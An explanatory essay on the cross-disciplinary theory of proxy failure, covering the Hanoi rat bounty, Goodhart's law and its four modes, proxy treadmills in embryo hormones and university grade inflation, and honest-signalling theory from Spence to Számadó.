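# Proxy treadmills and proxy cascades: the cross-disciplinary theory of proxy failure

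## Goals, proxies and the pressure that separates them

Proxy failure occurs when a measure diverges from the goal it stands in for. When a school system uses test scores to measure how well children are educated, teachers begin to teach what the test covers, and scores rise whether or not education improves. Economists call this Goodhart's law, and other fields have their own names for it. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) proposes that these names describe one process, which can occur in any system that pursues a goal through an imperfect measure, even if nobody in it intends to cheat. The paper's first example is a bounty on rats in colonial Hanoi.

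### The Hanoi rat bounty

In the 1890s the French administration built modern sewers in Hanoi, and brown rats arriving by ship and train from China moved into them. The historian Michael Vann, who reconstructed the episode from colonial archives, told Franceschini in *The Great Hanoi Rat Hunt* that rats climbed up the outflow pipes and came out of the toilets in French homes. Researchers had traced bubonic plague to the fleas that rats carry, and an epidemic was spreading out of southern China. In 1902 the government hired Vietnamese rat catchers and paid them for each corpse. It then opened the scheme to the whole city at one cent a rat. Vann told Gilbert (2018) in *Interview with Michael G. Vann* that officials asked only for the tail because they did not want thousands of dead rats at city hall.

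The figures looked good for a while. Vann started with a file of about a hundred identical forms recording the kills in two districts from April to July. Catchers killed a few hundred rats a day at first, then often between 7,000 and 14,000. Kills peaked on 12 June, when the hired catchers killed 20,114 rats, according to Saigoneer's *How Hanoi's Infectious Rats and Impish Locals Bamboozled the French in 1902*. Even that was too few, since a single pair can produce 35 to 70 young in a year. About three months after the tail bounty began, officials noticed live rats without tails. People were cutting off the tails and letting the animals go so that they could breed. Villagers on the edge of the city had set up rat farms, and smugglers were bringing in rats from all over Tonkin (northern Vietnam).

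The evidence for the fraud is stronger than the evidence for how much harm the bounty did. Vann told Saigoneer that the bounty was increasing the number of rats in the city. John and colleagues write that the breeders released their worthless stock when the programme ended, causing the population to surge. Vann's retellings to Franceschini and Gilbert end with the farms and the smuggling. Counting the living rats was never practicable, so the size of any final surge is uncertain.

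### Regulator, goal, agent, proxy

John and colleagues describe all such cases with four terms. The *regulator* is the part of a system that pursues a goal by rewarding or selecting others, which in Hanoi was the colonial government. The *goal* is the state the regulator seeks, in this case fewer rats. An *agent* is whatever the regulator rewards or selects, here the people who handed in tails. The *proxy* is the observable output or property of agents that the regulator uses in place of the goal, here the number of tails handed in.

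None of this requires a mind. A peahen that picks the showiest male need not be aiming for fitter young, so long as her choices work as if she were (some commentators dispute this way of speaking). Agents need not act at all. They only have to differ in how much of the proxy they show, so that feedback can favour some over others. In machine learning, for instance, the agents are candidate *policies* (a policy is the trained model regarded as a rule for choosing outputs), and the proxy is the value of an objective function, the formula that training uses to score those outputs.

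| Case | Regulator | Goal | Agents | Proxy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanoi, 1902 | Colonial government | Fewer rats | Residents delivering tails | Number of tails |
| School testing | Government, funders | Knowledge and skills | Teachers, schools | Test scores |
| Mate choice in peafowl | Peahens | Fit offspring | Peacocks | Plumage |
| Habit formation | Brain circuits that rank possible actions | The organism's wellbeing | Neural representations of actions and stimuli | Dopamine signals |
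| Machine learning | Training process | What the developers want | Candidate policies | Value of the objective function |

Whether something is a regulator or an agent depends on the relationship. A peahen is a regulator to the males that court her and an agent when she competes with other females. Proxy failure is therefore always relative to a particular regulator's goal, and the rat bounty, for example, served the rat farmers very well.

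### How the idea developed

The observation predates Goodhart's law, its best-known name. In 1940 the sociologist Robert Merton wrote about "goal displacement" in bureaucracies, where officials come to pursue the means instead of the end. The social scientist Donald Campbell, whose formulations go back to 1969, warned that the more a society relies on a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more people will corrupt the indicator. In a 1975 article on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart remarked that statistical regularities tend to collapse once the authorities use them for control.

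Manheim (2023), in *Building less-flawed metrics*, interprets Campbell as describing participants who exploit a metric, and Goodhart as describing inferences that fail when the rules of a system change. Goodhart's problem can occur without any cheating, because people's sensible responses to a new policy can stop earlier patterns from holding.

The best-known version of Goodhart's law is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, not Goodhart. Criticising the audit of British universities in 1997, she wrote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." A year earlier, in an essay on accountability, Keith Hoskin had given the law as "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure".

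Dakota McCoy and David Haig brought in biology in 2020, when they argued that embryos exploit the hormonal signals mothers use to screen them, much as students exploit grades. McCoy then joined Yohan John, Leigh Caldwell and Oliver Braganza for the 2024 article, which added neuroscience and proposed "proxy failure" as the general name. They modelled the term on "market failure", which also covers markets that still partly work. The journal published the article with 20 commentaries and a reply that changed one of the definitions, as discussed later under closed and open failure.

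### Why regulators use proxies at all

If proxies are so troublesome, a regulator might try to reward the goal directly. John and colleagues give three reasons why it usually cannot.

One is *legibility*, a term borrowed from the political scientist James Scott for what an authority can see. Hanoi could not count its living rats. Even if it could have, a census would have given one figure for the whole city, so no single catcher's pay could have depended on it, and each catcher would have done best to leave the sewers to somebody else. Tails were easy to count and could be credited to the person who brought them in. Braganza makes the same point about schools in the University of Bonn's *What do peacock's feathers have to do with test scores in education?* (2023), noting that nobody can look into students' heads.

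The difficulty of prediction also limits how well a measure can match a goal. To capture a complex goal perfectly, a measure would have to account for every consequence of everything an agent might do, including things no agent has done yet. Hanoi's officials, for example, would have had to foresee the rat farms. Evolution likewise could not have adapted an organism to chemicals that none of its ancestors encountered.

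The remaining reason is the need to choose. A regulator that must pick the better of any two options, and do so consistently (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C), ends up with a ranking, and one can write a ranking as a single number for each option. The number may summarise a lot of information, as an exam average does. The need to choose explains why proxies tend to be single scales, but a single scale could in principle be perfect. The other two reasons, the limits on sight and foresight, make it wrong.

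Some goals don't allow any consistent ranking. Manheim gives the example of a committee whose members want incompatible things, so there may be no metric that correlates positively with what every member wants. Manheim notes that Campbell and Goodhart both assumed that the goal was coherent and that people understood it.

### Two conditions and three kinds of action

An imperfect proxy does no special harm when it is only used to keep records. John and colleagues argue that it comes under pressure to fail when two conditions are met. First, agents receive feedback that depends on the proxy, such as pay, rank, survival or reinforcement. Higher stakes make the pressure stronger. Second, the system is complex enough that many causal paths lead to the proxy, some of them partly independent of the goal.

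Their causal diagram divides agents' possible actions into three kinds. Some serve the goal without changing the proxy. Blocking drains or clearing away food waste, for example, would have reduced Hanoi's rat population without producing any tails. Others serve both, such as killing a sewer rat and handing in its tail, which is what the regulator hopes to pay for. The rest raise only the proxy, such as cutting the tail off a rat but leaving it alive, or importing a rat from the countryside.

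Feedback on the proxy rewards shared actions and proxy-only actions at the same rate, and doesn't reward goal-only actions, so people favor whichever rewarded action is easier. Suppose that getting a tail takes an hour of filthy work in the sewers but twenty minutes on a farm. Farming then earns three times as much per hour, so people shift their effort to it from hunting and from any drain-blocking they would otherwise have done. If hunting had been the easier way to get a tail, the same bounty would have worked. Breeding rats also worked directly against the goal, because farmed rats that escape or that their owners release add to the population. John and colleagues point out that a proper diagram of Hanoi would need an extra arrow from the proxy to the goal to show this harm.

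In the cases that John and colleagues review, actions that improve only the proxy often seem easier than those that also serve the goal. The more paths a system contains, the more likely it is that at least one of them is easy, though John and colleagues acknowledge that the link between complexity and failure has not yet been rigorously tested. They also give a reason to expect failure even if proxy-only actions are no easier. A regulator chooses a proxy under a finite set of circumstances, and proxy and goal might diverge in endlessly many others, so even random change would tend to weaken the link between them. Optimisation adds to this by steering the search towards whatever yields the most proxy, as when people started farming rats because tails had acquired a price.

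### Pressure is not yet failure

Strathern's sentence reads as a prediction that the measure will go bad. John and colleagues make a weaker claim, that the proxy diverges from the goal only when nothing counterbalances the pressure. Several things can counterbalance it. The proxy may have such a tight causal link to the goal that there is no easy way to produce it. Agents may all inflate their scores together, as students do when grades drift upwards, while their ranking remains informative. A regulator may be able to tolerate a noisier measure. Regulators may also face selection themselves. Braganza told the University of Bonn that a firm whose internal indicators lead it to make useless products will not last in a competitive market, and that managers who know this monitor the indicators.

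A measure can therefore be under heavy pressure and still be worth using, and finding a gaming strategy does not establish how badly a proxy has failed. Judging that requires some independent view of the goal, and proxies are usually used because no such view is available.

### Closed and open failure

The original article covered only proxies that get worse because agents or selection optimise them. Several commentators used "proxy failure" more widely, to include proxies that had been poor from the start. In their reply, John and colleagues accepted both uses and gave them separate names. *Closed* proxy failure occurs when optimising a proxy makes it worse. *Open* proxy failure is a poor fit between proxy and goal for any other reason.

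The distinction matters because the remedies can be opposite. In a closed failure, increasing the incentive makes things worse. A bounty of two cents a tail, for example, would have led to more rat farms. In an open failure, relying more on the proxy does not weaken its relation to the goal, so if that relation is even weakly positive, heavier reliance may bring the goal closer.

Quotas against racism and sexism are the test case in the exchange. In a commentary, Szocik objected that quotas in some Western institutions do nothing for millions of women elsewhere, and that they tend to help an unrepresentative part of a minority. John and colleagues answered that these are open failures, and that if a measure doesn't help people in places where it isn't used, it should be used more widely. Szocik also worried that quotas provoke a backlash against the people they benefit and create an illusion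 of success. Those would be closed failures, and stricter quotas could make them worse.

It can be hard to tell whether a failure is open or closed. In another commentary, Higgins and colleagues complained that psychologists accept test scores as measures of mental traits without enough evidence that the scores are valid. If the goal is to understand the trait, the failure is open, because the trait is hard to observe. If the goal is to publish valid measurements, the failure is closed, because competition for journal space, which favours simple scores over careful validation, is part of the cause. One therefore has to say whose goal is at stake and what is being optimised before choosing a remedy.

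### Four ways a measure can part from its goal

In 2018 David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four ways closed failure can happen, which are usually called the four modes of Goodhart's law.

- **Regressional:** picking the highest values of a noisy proxy also picks out favourable noise, so the goal falls short of what the proxy suggested. Height goes with skill at basketball, but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest people. If skill and noise vary equally and independently along bell curves, someone four points above average on the proxy will on average be only two points above on the goal.
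- **Extremal:** optimisation pushes into a range where the old relation no longer holds. Very tall people tend to be less well coordinated than moderately tall ones, as Manheim observes, so a scout who looked only for extreme height would leave the range in which height was a useful guide.
- **Causal:** an intervention raises the proxy without touching what made it go together with the goal. A college that compels attendance, because students who attend learn more, may fill the room with people who sleep.
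- **Adversarial:** agents with aims of their own respond to the proxy by changing the world in ways that destroy its link with the goal, as the rat farmers did.

The modes of proxy failure are not sharply separated. If a teacher notices that students who ask questions learn more, and starts giving marks for questions, students will ask a lot of them. This failure could count as causal, because rewarding questions bypasses whatever made questioners learn more, or as adversarial, because the students are after marks. For this reason, John and colleagues regard the two modes as functionally equivalent, differing only in how the proxy comes to be optimised.

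Each of the four modes describes a single separation of measure from goal, and Hanoi's tail bounty ended after one. Many regulators instead revise the measure and continue. McCoy and Haig named the repeated cycle, in which agents exploit each revised measure and the regulator revises it again, the *proxy treadmill*. The *proxy cascade* is John and colleagues' claim about systems with several levels, in which each level's proxy becomes the goal of the level below. They argue that selection at the top limits proxy failure at every lower level.

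## The proxy treadmill: repeated exploitation and revision of a measure

In each round of a proxy treadmill, agents find a way to raise the proxy without serving the goal, and the regulator then revises the proxy. McCoy and Haig proposed the term in *Embryo Selection and Mate Choice* to help explain why so many animals have elaborate displays. They compare mate choice to a high-stakes exam. Females do better if they pick fit males, but unfit males benefit from being picked anyway. According to John and colleagues, a conflict of interest like this is enough to create a treadmill.

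### One full round

McCoy and Haig illustrate a round of the treadmill with an imaginary species of bird. Males colour their feathers with carotenoids, red and yellow pigments that a bird has to metabolise, so a redder male probably has a healthier metabolism. Females that prefer red males therefore have fitter chicks, and the preference spreads.

Some males then evolve structures in their feathers that make them look 25 per cent redder with the same amount of pigment. Females favour these males, healthy or not, so the structures spread. Healthy males without the structures lose their advantage, and a female that judges by redness alone now makes worse choices than her ancestors did.

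Selection now favours females that choose differently. They might accept only males that are 25 per cent redder than before, or they might also consider another trait, such as how vigorously a male dances. Either change makes their choices more reliable again, but it also gives males something new to exaggerate, which starts the next round.

Females don't drop the old preference, though. A female that ignored redness might find a fit mate, but her sons would be dull and other females would reject them. McCoy and Haig use the term *aesthetic residue* for traits that remain attractive after they stop being informative. Males now have to be red and dance well. Requirements accumulate in the same way when social networks try to detect automated accounts. A bot's makers have to fake each new sign of being human while still faking the old ones, or the detection software will catch the bot.

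### Instability, escalation and elaboration

John and colleagues list three hallmarks of a treadmill. *Instability* means that the system does not settle, because agents keep varying and some eventually find a new way to raise the proxy. *Escalation* is an increase in the same proxy, such as longer peacock tails or higher test scores. *Elaboration* is a change in the proxy or the addition of another. Peacocks' tails acquire complicated shapes, for example, and universities that can no longer tell applicants apart by their grades start asking about extracurricular activities. McCoy and Haig suggest that American tax law is so cumbersome for the same reason, since people and companies gain so much by getting around it.

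Escalation and elaboration leave visible evidence, but instability is harder to establish because most observations capture a system at a single moment. The usual models in economics and biology also assume an equilibrium, so they show only how far proxy and goal have diverged once the divergence has stopped growing. John and colleagues suspect that such models miss much of what is interesting about proxy failure. But they don't think every treadmill continues forever. Some proxies inflate and then collapse, as the Hanoi bounty did, while others stay inflated and give the regulator less information than before.

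### Embryos and chorionic gonadotropin

McCoy and Haig's main example is human pregnancy. They consider it easier to study than courtship because the signals are hormones inside one body and biologists understand the genes behind them.

A mother's body saves a great deal by ending a pregnancy early if the embryo is unlikely to thrive. At least 22 per cent of human embryos, and perhaps more than 70 per cent, die in the first month after conception. An embryo survives only if its mother keeps producing progesterone, the hormone that maintains the lining of the uterus. Until about the seventh week, the pregnancy relies on progesterone from the corpus luteum, which forms in the ovary from the follicle that released the egg. In most mammals, the corpus luteum keeps working as long as the mother's pituitary gland supplies enough luteinizing hormone (LH). If the supply falls short, progesterone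 drops and the embryo dies.

Embryos of monkeys, apes and humans make chorionic gonadotropin (CG), a hormone that acts on the corpus luteum as LH does. Horses and their relatives evolved a version independently. An embryo that releases enough CG into its mother's blood can keep the pregnancy going even if her LH is low.

McCoy and Haig reconstruct the history as a series of rounds. The first embryos to make CG bypassed whatever check mothers' bodies had used, which McCoy and Haig liken to a student forging an A+ on a report card. Mothers then evolved to need much more of the hormone after ovulation, so only embryos that produced a lot of it survived. This made CG informative because it is a protein with sugars attached, and an embryo that produces plenty of it probably has cells that can build proteins and attach sugars properly.

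Embryos then evolved two ways to raise the level of CG without being any healthier. One was to carry more copies of the gene for the part of the molecule that distinguishes it from LH. Humans have six copies in each set of chromosomes, and rhesus macaques have three. The other was to make the hormone last longer. LH has a half-life in the blood of 21 to 25 minutes. Human CG has an extra piece at one end, and measurements of the hormone's half-life range from 11 to 462 hours. At the same constant rate of production, the level in the blood is proportional to the half-life, so even the lowest figure implies at least 26 times as much CG as LH. Horse CG also lasts longer than horse LH. In one experiment, 75 per cent of the CG and 25 per cent of the LH remained in circulation after 30 minutes.

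Biologists have inferred most of this history from its outcome. They have counted the gene copies, measured the half-lives and compared species. The amount of LH needed to sustain a pregnancy rises steeply after ovulation only in groups whose embryos make CG. That pattern and the separate origins of CG in primates and horses are the best evidence for an arms race.

However, nobody observed the order of events. McCoy and Haig conjecture that CG began as a form of cheating, and they call the mothers' rising threshold a predicted countermeasure. It is also uncertain whether mothers' bodies ever used CG as a measure of embryo quality. Even if the amount of CG was never related to an embryo's health, a gene that helps embryos stay in the womb could spread, and mothers could evolve to respond less to the hormone. That arms race between mother and embryo would produce much the same gene copies and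 half-lives without being a proxy treadmill.

### Inflation and loss of information

A proxy can rise a long way without becoming less useful. Suppose that a candidate's score is the sum of two parts:

score = quality + gaming skill

Gaming skill here means the points a candidate can add without being any better. Suppose also that quality and gaming skill are independent, so that knowing a candidate's quality doesn't help predict their gaming skill. Vq is the variance of quality (a measure of how much candidates differ in it), and Vg is the variance of gaming skill. The share of the variance in scores due to quality is then Vq/(Vq + Vg). The table sets Vq at 1. Its last column assumes that both parts follow bell curves, and gives the chance that the higher scorer of two random candidates is the better one, compared with 50 per cent for a coin toss.

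| Vg | Share of score variance due to quality | Chance that the higher scorer is better |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 75% |
| 4 | 0.2 | 65% |

The damage depends on how much gaming skill varies, not on how much gaming there is. If every candidate adds 20 points, Vg is zero. The average rises by 20, the ranking stays the same, and the regulator can restore the old standard by raising the pass mark by 20. The candidates may have wasted their effort, but the score is as informative as before. If half of them add 40 points and the rest add none, the average still rises by 20, but many weaker candidates overtake better ones.

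The extra gene copies for CG could have had both effects at different times. While only some embryos in an ancestral population carried an extra copy, those embryos had an advantage unrelated to their health. Once every embryo carried it, that advantage disappeared. A trick can therefore make a proxy less informative while it spreads, then restore the lost information once every individual uses it. The only lasting change is a higher level of the proxy.

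Uniform inflation does destroy information if the scale has a maximum, because candidates of different quality end up tied there. Axios' *Harvard votes on limiting "A" grades* (2026) reports that A's made up a third of all marks at Harvard in 2010 and over 60 per cent by 2025, and that more than 50 members of one graduating class had perfect averages. An employer can't rank those graduates by their grades. Hormone levels and tail lengths have no fixed maximum, so they can increase for longer before they stop distinguishing competitors.

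The assumption that gaming skill is independent of quality also matters. When the two variances are equal, the score accounts for half of the variation in quality if the two are independent. If weaker candidates try harder to look good, and the correlation between gaming skill and quality is −0.5, it accounts for only a quarter. If the correlation is +0.5, it accounts for three quarters, which is roughly how a costly signal can remain honest.

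*Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) analyses a fuller version of this problem. In its model, people differ in their *natural action*, which is what they would do with no one to impress, and in their *gaming ability*, which determines how easily they can do more. An observer who sees only the final action can't separate the two. As the stakes rise, the action reveals more about gaming ability and less about the natural action.

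The simple model can represent stakes as a factor k that multiplies gaming skill, so that higher stakes lead everyone to use more of their skill. The variance due to gaming is then k² × Vg. If Vq and Vg are both 1, stakes of 0, 1 and 2 produce the three rows of the table, and doubling the stakes from 1 to 2 quadruples the gaming variance.

Frankel and Kartik also find that people's actions can become less informative to existing observers when new observers can see them too. A teacher's weekly quiz might become a worse guide to what the class has understood if universities started using it for admissions. Another of their papers, *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), recommends that decision-makers commit to underusing data that people can manipulate. Their work explains how a measure loses information. The treadmill adds the claim that regulators respond by changing the measure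 and that agents then exploit the new one.

### Why uninformative proxies persist

The first regulator to drop a proxy that has stopped working may suffer if other regulators keep using it, as the female with the dull sons does. This is called a *first-mover disadvantage*. McCoy and Haig's example from human institutions is Princeton University's attempt to stop grade inflation.

The share of A grades at Princeton rose from 30 per cent in 1974 to 48 per cent in 2003, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Grading, Unbound*. The Harvard Crimson reported at the time that A's made up 44 to 55 per cent of grades at 11 leading universities, including Princeton. In 2004 Princeton's faculty voted 156 to 84 for a policy recommending that no more than 35 per cent of each department's grades be in the A range. No comparable university followed, and Princeton abandoned the target in 2014. McCoy and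 Haig note that some students chose to go elsewhere and that critics thought low grades could hurt graduates applying for jobs.

Princeton's own review supports only part of this explanation. Princeton University's *Princeton faculty approves changes to grading policy* (2014) reports that the committee found no measurable harm to students' chances of getting jobs, fellowships or places in graduate school. Its main reasons for dropping the target were psychological, since students felt that they were competing for a limited supply of A's. However, the committee also found that potential applicants wrongly thought Princeton might not reward good work properly, and Yale Daily News reported that faculty who favoured repeal cited damage to application rates. Acting alone may therefore have hurt Princeton, but the harm seems to have come from what applicants believed about the policy, not from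 how employers treated its graduates. This differs from the biological argument, in which the dull sons really do lose out.

Since 2014, each Princeton department has set its own grading standards. Cipriano (2026) reports in *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* that two-thirds of the university's grades are now in the A range. Clarence Rowley, the engineering professor who chaired the 2014 committee, told Cipriano that it may have been "overly optimistic" to expect departments to curb grade inflation.

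Harvard will soon provide another test. In May 2026 its faculty voted 458 to 201 to limit A's in each course to 20 per cent of the undergraduates plus four students, so a class of 100 could have at most 24 A's. The cap and a shift from grade point averages to average percentile ranks will both take effect in the fall of 2027, according to Harvard University's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. Percentile ranks record a student's position, not the mark, so uniform inflation doesn't affect them. The cap doesn't cover A-minuses, so instructors can still give those generously.

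Harvard is also less isolated than Princeton was. The Daily Princetonian's *While other schools weigh grading reforms, Princeton remains silent* (2026) describes most of Princeton's peers as acting against grade inflation, although The Daily Pennsylvanian's *As other Ivy Leagues rein in grade inflation, Penn is weighing whether* (2026) reports that Penn has not yet outlined a policy. If Princeton's target failed because Princeton was isolated, Harvard's cap should have a better chance of lasting. If Harvard repeals the cap even though other universities have adopted their own limits, the cause is probably something else, such as the kind of stress that Princeton's students felt.

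Bad proxies can also persist for simpler reasons. John and colleagues mention *slack*, where selection on the regulator is too weak to remove a poor proxy. They also point out that getting better information may take more time or effort than it is worth. A female bird that spent weeks inspecting every male might choose a fitter mate but miss the breeding season.

### Fisherian runaway and predator–prey races

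The argument about unattractive sons comes from the biologist Ronald Fisher, who used it to explain how a preference can drive a trait to extremes. Suppose some peahens prefer long tails. Their chicks tend to inherit genes for the preference from the mother and genes for a long tail from the father. When long-tailed males breed more, they spread the preference too, which makes long tails even more attractive in the next generation. This *Fisherian runaway* can occur even if tail length has nothing to do with health.

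John and colleagues call the treadmill a generalisation of Fisherian runaway, because a treadmill doesn't depend on any particular link between trait and preference. But runaway can occur without a treadmill. It can begin with a trait that was never informative, and it doesn't require faked signals or revised standards. It therefore seems clearer to treat them as separate processes that can occur together, with runaway maintaining old preferences while the treadmill adds new ones. Both can produce exaggerated traits, and John and colleagues cite models in which runaway also makes traits more elaborate, so we can't tell from a peacock's tail alone which process produced it.

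Predator–prey races also differ from a treadmill in that neither animal needs to interpret a signal. Faster cheetahs select for faster gazelles, which in turn select for faster cheetahs, and a faster gazelle really is harder to catch. In a treadmill, agents get better at appearing to have a quality that the regulator can't observe directly.

### Evidence against a treadmill

The theory allows for proxies that break down, proxies that inflate but stay informative, and proxies that never change because nobody can fake them. Researchers should therefore decide in advance what would count as evidence against a treadmill in a particular case. To establish a treadmill, they would have to show that agents found ways to raise the proxy without improving, that these ways spread and made the proxy less informative, and that the regulator changed the proxy for that reason. This sequence would also have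 to happen more than once.

Rising scores alone do not show inflation. Smita Brunnermeier, an economics professor at Princeton, told Cipriano that higher grades in the department reflect better exams and theses, because students have far more resources than they did a decade ago. If she is right, the grades rose without inflation. At Harvard, by contrast, the share of flat A's fell from 60 to 53 per cent in one semester after the university urged instructors to curb inflation. Students' work is unlikely to have worsened that quickly, so lenient marking probably contributed to the earlier figure.

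A change of proxy counts as a round of the treadmill only if it is a response to cheating. Hanoi's switch from rat corpses to rat tails, for example, does not count because it was not a response to cheating.

The best evidence that a treadmill is absent would be a proxy that still matches an independent measure of quality after long, high-stakes competition, even though there are known ways to fake it and the regulator has never changed its standard. For pregnancy, McCoy and Haig predict that in species whose embryos imitate maternal hormones, the binding sites of mothers' receptors will have evolved rapidly to resist the imitations. If those sites have changed no faster than in other mammals, the case for a maternal countermeasure would be weaker. Rapid change would support the idea of a conflict, but to show that CG is a proxy for quality, researchers would also need to find that embryos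 that produce more of it are healthier in other respects.

McCoy and Haig predict that females will rely on more independent courtship signals in lineages where few males succeed in mating. A comparison across many species could disprove this. McCoy and Haig leave open whether signals with a long history in a group of species should be especially reliable, because they survived by being hard to fake, or should be remnants that still attract females but no longer indicate male quality, so neither finding would count against the treadmill.

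## Honest signals: when cost or causation keeps a proxy informative

Signalling theory provides the main argument that a proxy can stay informative even though agents would gain by faking it. Biologists call a signal *honest*, whatever the signaller's intentions, if it correlates with quality closely enough that a receiver does better by responding to it than by ignoring it. A signal can be honest because the cost of faking it exceeds the benefit, or because it physically depends on the quality.

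### Spence's job applicants

The economist Michael Spence published the argument from cost in 1973. Employers can't see how able an applicant is, and every applicant wants the higher salary offered to able ones. But if education takes less able people more time, money and effort, employers can require so much of it that only able applicants find it worthwhile. In Spence's model, employers can therefore identify able applicants by their education, even if it teaches them nothing useful.

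A small example shows how this works. Being chosen is worth 10 to any sender. Each unit of signal costs a strong sender 1 and a weak sender 2, and the regulator chooses everyone who reaches a required level. If the level is 6, a strong sender pays 6 and comes out 4 ahead, while a weak sender would pay 12 and lose 2. Only the strong send the signal. Any level above 5 and up to 10 separates them in this way (assuming that a strong sender who would just break even still takes part). At 5 or below, weak senders can afford to join in, and above 10 the signal isn't worth it for anyone. In general, a level works if

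value ÷ weak sender's unit cost < level ≤ value ÷ strong sender's unit cost

Now suppose weak senders find a trick that makes the signal cheaper for them.

| Weak sender's cost per unit | Levels that separate strong from weak |
|---|---|
| 2 | Above 5, up to 10 |
| 1.5 | Above 6.7, up to 10 |
| 1.25 | Above 8, up to 10 |
| 1 | None |

If the trick lowers the weak sender's cost to 1.5, the old level of 6 no longer works, but a level of 7 does. Raising the level is the escalation of the proxy treadmill, and it increases the strong senders' costs. If the weak sender's cost falls to 1, raising the level is useless and the regulator has to switch to a different signal, which is elaboration. Signalling theory and the treadmill are therefore compatible. Whether a proxy lasts depends on whether the difference in costs between weak and strong senders lasts, and Spence's model takes that difference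 as given.

A difference in benefits can also keep a signal honest. A hungry chick gains more from a meal than a well-fed one, so begging can be honest even if a call has the same cost for both.

### Zahavi's handicap and Grafen's model

The biologist Amotz Zahavi proposed the *handicap principle* in 1975 to explain ornaments such as the peacock's train. He reasoned that a long train makes survival harder, so a male that survives with one has passed a test. On this view, the train evolved because it is a burden. He later wrote that waste makes a signal reliable.

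Other biologists were unconvinced. Richard Dawkins remarked that by Zahavi's logic, selection should favour males with only one leg and one eye. John Maynard Smith pointed out that a peahen's chicks inherit the burden along with any good genes, and in the early genetic models, the good genes did not make up for it.

In a two-page letter in 1977, Zahavi made a different suggestion, that males might adjust their displays to their condition because a display of a given size is a greater burden on a weak male than on a strong one. Alan Grafen turned this into a mathematical model in 1990, with a stable state in which better males advertise more and females judge them correctly. Grafen concluded that Zahavi had been right and that honesty requires waste. Most biologists accepted this, and Maynard Smith publicly apologised to Zahavi.

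Penn and Számadó (2019), in *The Handicap Principle*, argue that Grafen's model supports the 1977 letter but not the handicap principle. They describe the model as nearly identical to Spence's. In it, males invest in display because display brings matings. The display stays honest because *marginal cost*, the cost of adding a little more signal, differs between males.

The numerical example supports them. If a unit costs every sender 1, a required level of 9 imposes a high cost, but weak senders meet it as readily as strong ones, so the regulator learns nothing. If a unit costs strong senders nothing and weak senders 2, a required level of 6 costs strong senders nothing and still keeps out weak ones. A high cost to strong senders is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for an honest signal.

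### Honest signals that cost nothing

Számadó, Zachar and colleagues (2023), in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs*, prove a general version of this result. In their model a receiver can share some amount *z* of a resource, and the amount that would be best for the receiver is *ẑ*. A sender would normally want more. For the signal to be honest, something has to change the sender's payoff so that asking for *ẑ* is also best for the sender. In the simplest case, the payoff near that point is approximately

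payoff = B + D − ε(z − ẑ)²

B is the sender's benefit from receiving *ẑ*. D is what an honest sender of that quality gains or loses by signalling, so a negative D is a cost. ε measures how quickly the payoff falls when the sender asks for a different amount. As long as ε is positive, the payoff is highest at *ẑ*. Changing D raises or lowers the whole curve, but the peak stays at *ẑ*, so an honest signal can be costly, free or even profitable in itself. Senders stay honest because asking for any other amount would lower their payoff, a penalty that honest senders never incur.

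Grafen's model produced costly signals because it also assumed that larger signals always cost more and that the lowest-quality males send none. Those assumptions may be realistic for many animals, so real signals may be costly even though honesty does not require it.

Számadó, Samu and Takács (2022), in *Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling*, tested the same idea on 196 students in Budapest. A computer randomly assigned each sender high or low quality, and the sender picked one of two symbols. A receiver who saw only the symbol then decided whether to give the sender a prize worth 1,200 forints. Receivers earned the same sum for rewarding a high-quality sender or refusing a low-quality one.

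Signals matched quality 71 per cent of the time in treatments where the stronger signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the weaker one, but cost high-quality senders only 200 more. They matched 49 per cent of the time when both signals cost the same, and 56 per cent when the stronger one cost everybody 1,500 more. The experimenters separately varied what high-quality senders paid for the stronger signal. Signals matched quality 60 per cent of the time when these senders paid 100 forints, 57 per cent when they paid nothing and 59 per cent when they received 100, which is not a significant difference.

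The results favour trade-offs over waste as the explanation for honest signals, but the signals were far from fully honest. Even in the best treatments, receivers made the right decision only 58 per cent of the time. The experimenters also set the costs themselves, so the study shows that people can learn to use a cost difference, but not how often such differences occur in nature.

A model of this kind shows that an honest state would be stable if a population reached it, but evolution might settle in a partly dishonest one. Penn and Számadó also raise a problem with mate choice, taken from the economists Georg Nöldeke and Larry Samuelson, who modelled females whose own success depended on how well their mates survived. Honest signalling in that model was stable only if the females did not share the burden of the males' advertising, but a peahen does share it when her sons inherit a cumbersome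 train.

### Index signals

An *index signal* is causally tied to the quality it shows, so an animal without the quality cannot easily produce the signal. The calls of toads and red deer stags, for example, reliably indicate body size, which biologists usually attribute to anatomy. In the numerical example, an index would make a weak sender's cost of reaching the required level infinite. Some theorists therefore treat costly signals and indices as two ends of one scale.

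Penn and Számadó recommend calling a trait a *putative* index until someone demonstrates the constraint. This seems wise, because agents may simply not have found a way around an apparent constraint yet. Chorionic gonadotropin may be an example, since McCoy and Haig think that embryos evolved ways around the need for healthy cells.

### Carotenoid colours and bird quality

The red and yellow feathers of many birds are a textbook example of an honest signal. The colour comes from carotenoids, pigments that birds must get from food. One explanation is that carotenoids are useful elsewhere in the body, so only a healthy bird can spare them for its feathers. Another applies to birds that convert the pigments before using them, such as house finches, which turn yellow carotenoids red. If conversion relies on the same cellular machinery that keeps a bird healthy, colour from converted pigments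 should work as an index and be a better guide to health than colour from unconverted ones.

Weaver, Santos and colleagues (2018), in *Carotenoid metabolism strengthens the link between feather coloration and individual quality*, compared these explanations by combining 191 estimates from 50 studies of 19 songbird species. The table gives the average correlation between richness of colour and each kind of quality, with 95 per cent credible intervals. (The figures are on a transformed scale that differs little from ordinary correlations at this size.)

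| Measure of quality | Converted pigments | Unconverted pigments |
|---|---|---|
| All measures | 0.26 (0.06 to 0.49) | 0.09 (−0.12 to 0.29) |
| Parasite resistance | 0.44 (0.17 to 0.69) | 0.01 (−0.24 to 0.28) |
| Reproduction and parenting | 0.34 (0.02 to 0.62) | 0.10 (−0.18 to 0.31) |
| Immune function and oxidative stress | 0.10 (−0.19 to 0.37) | 0.11 (−0.14 to 0.37) |
| Body condition | 0.08 (−0.16 to 0.36) | 0.11 (−0.19 to 0.39) |

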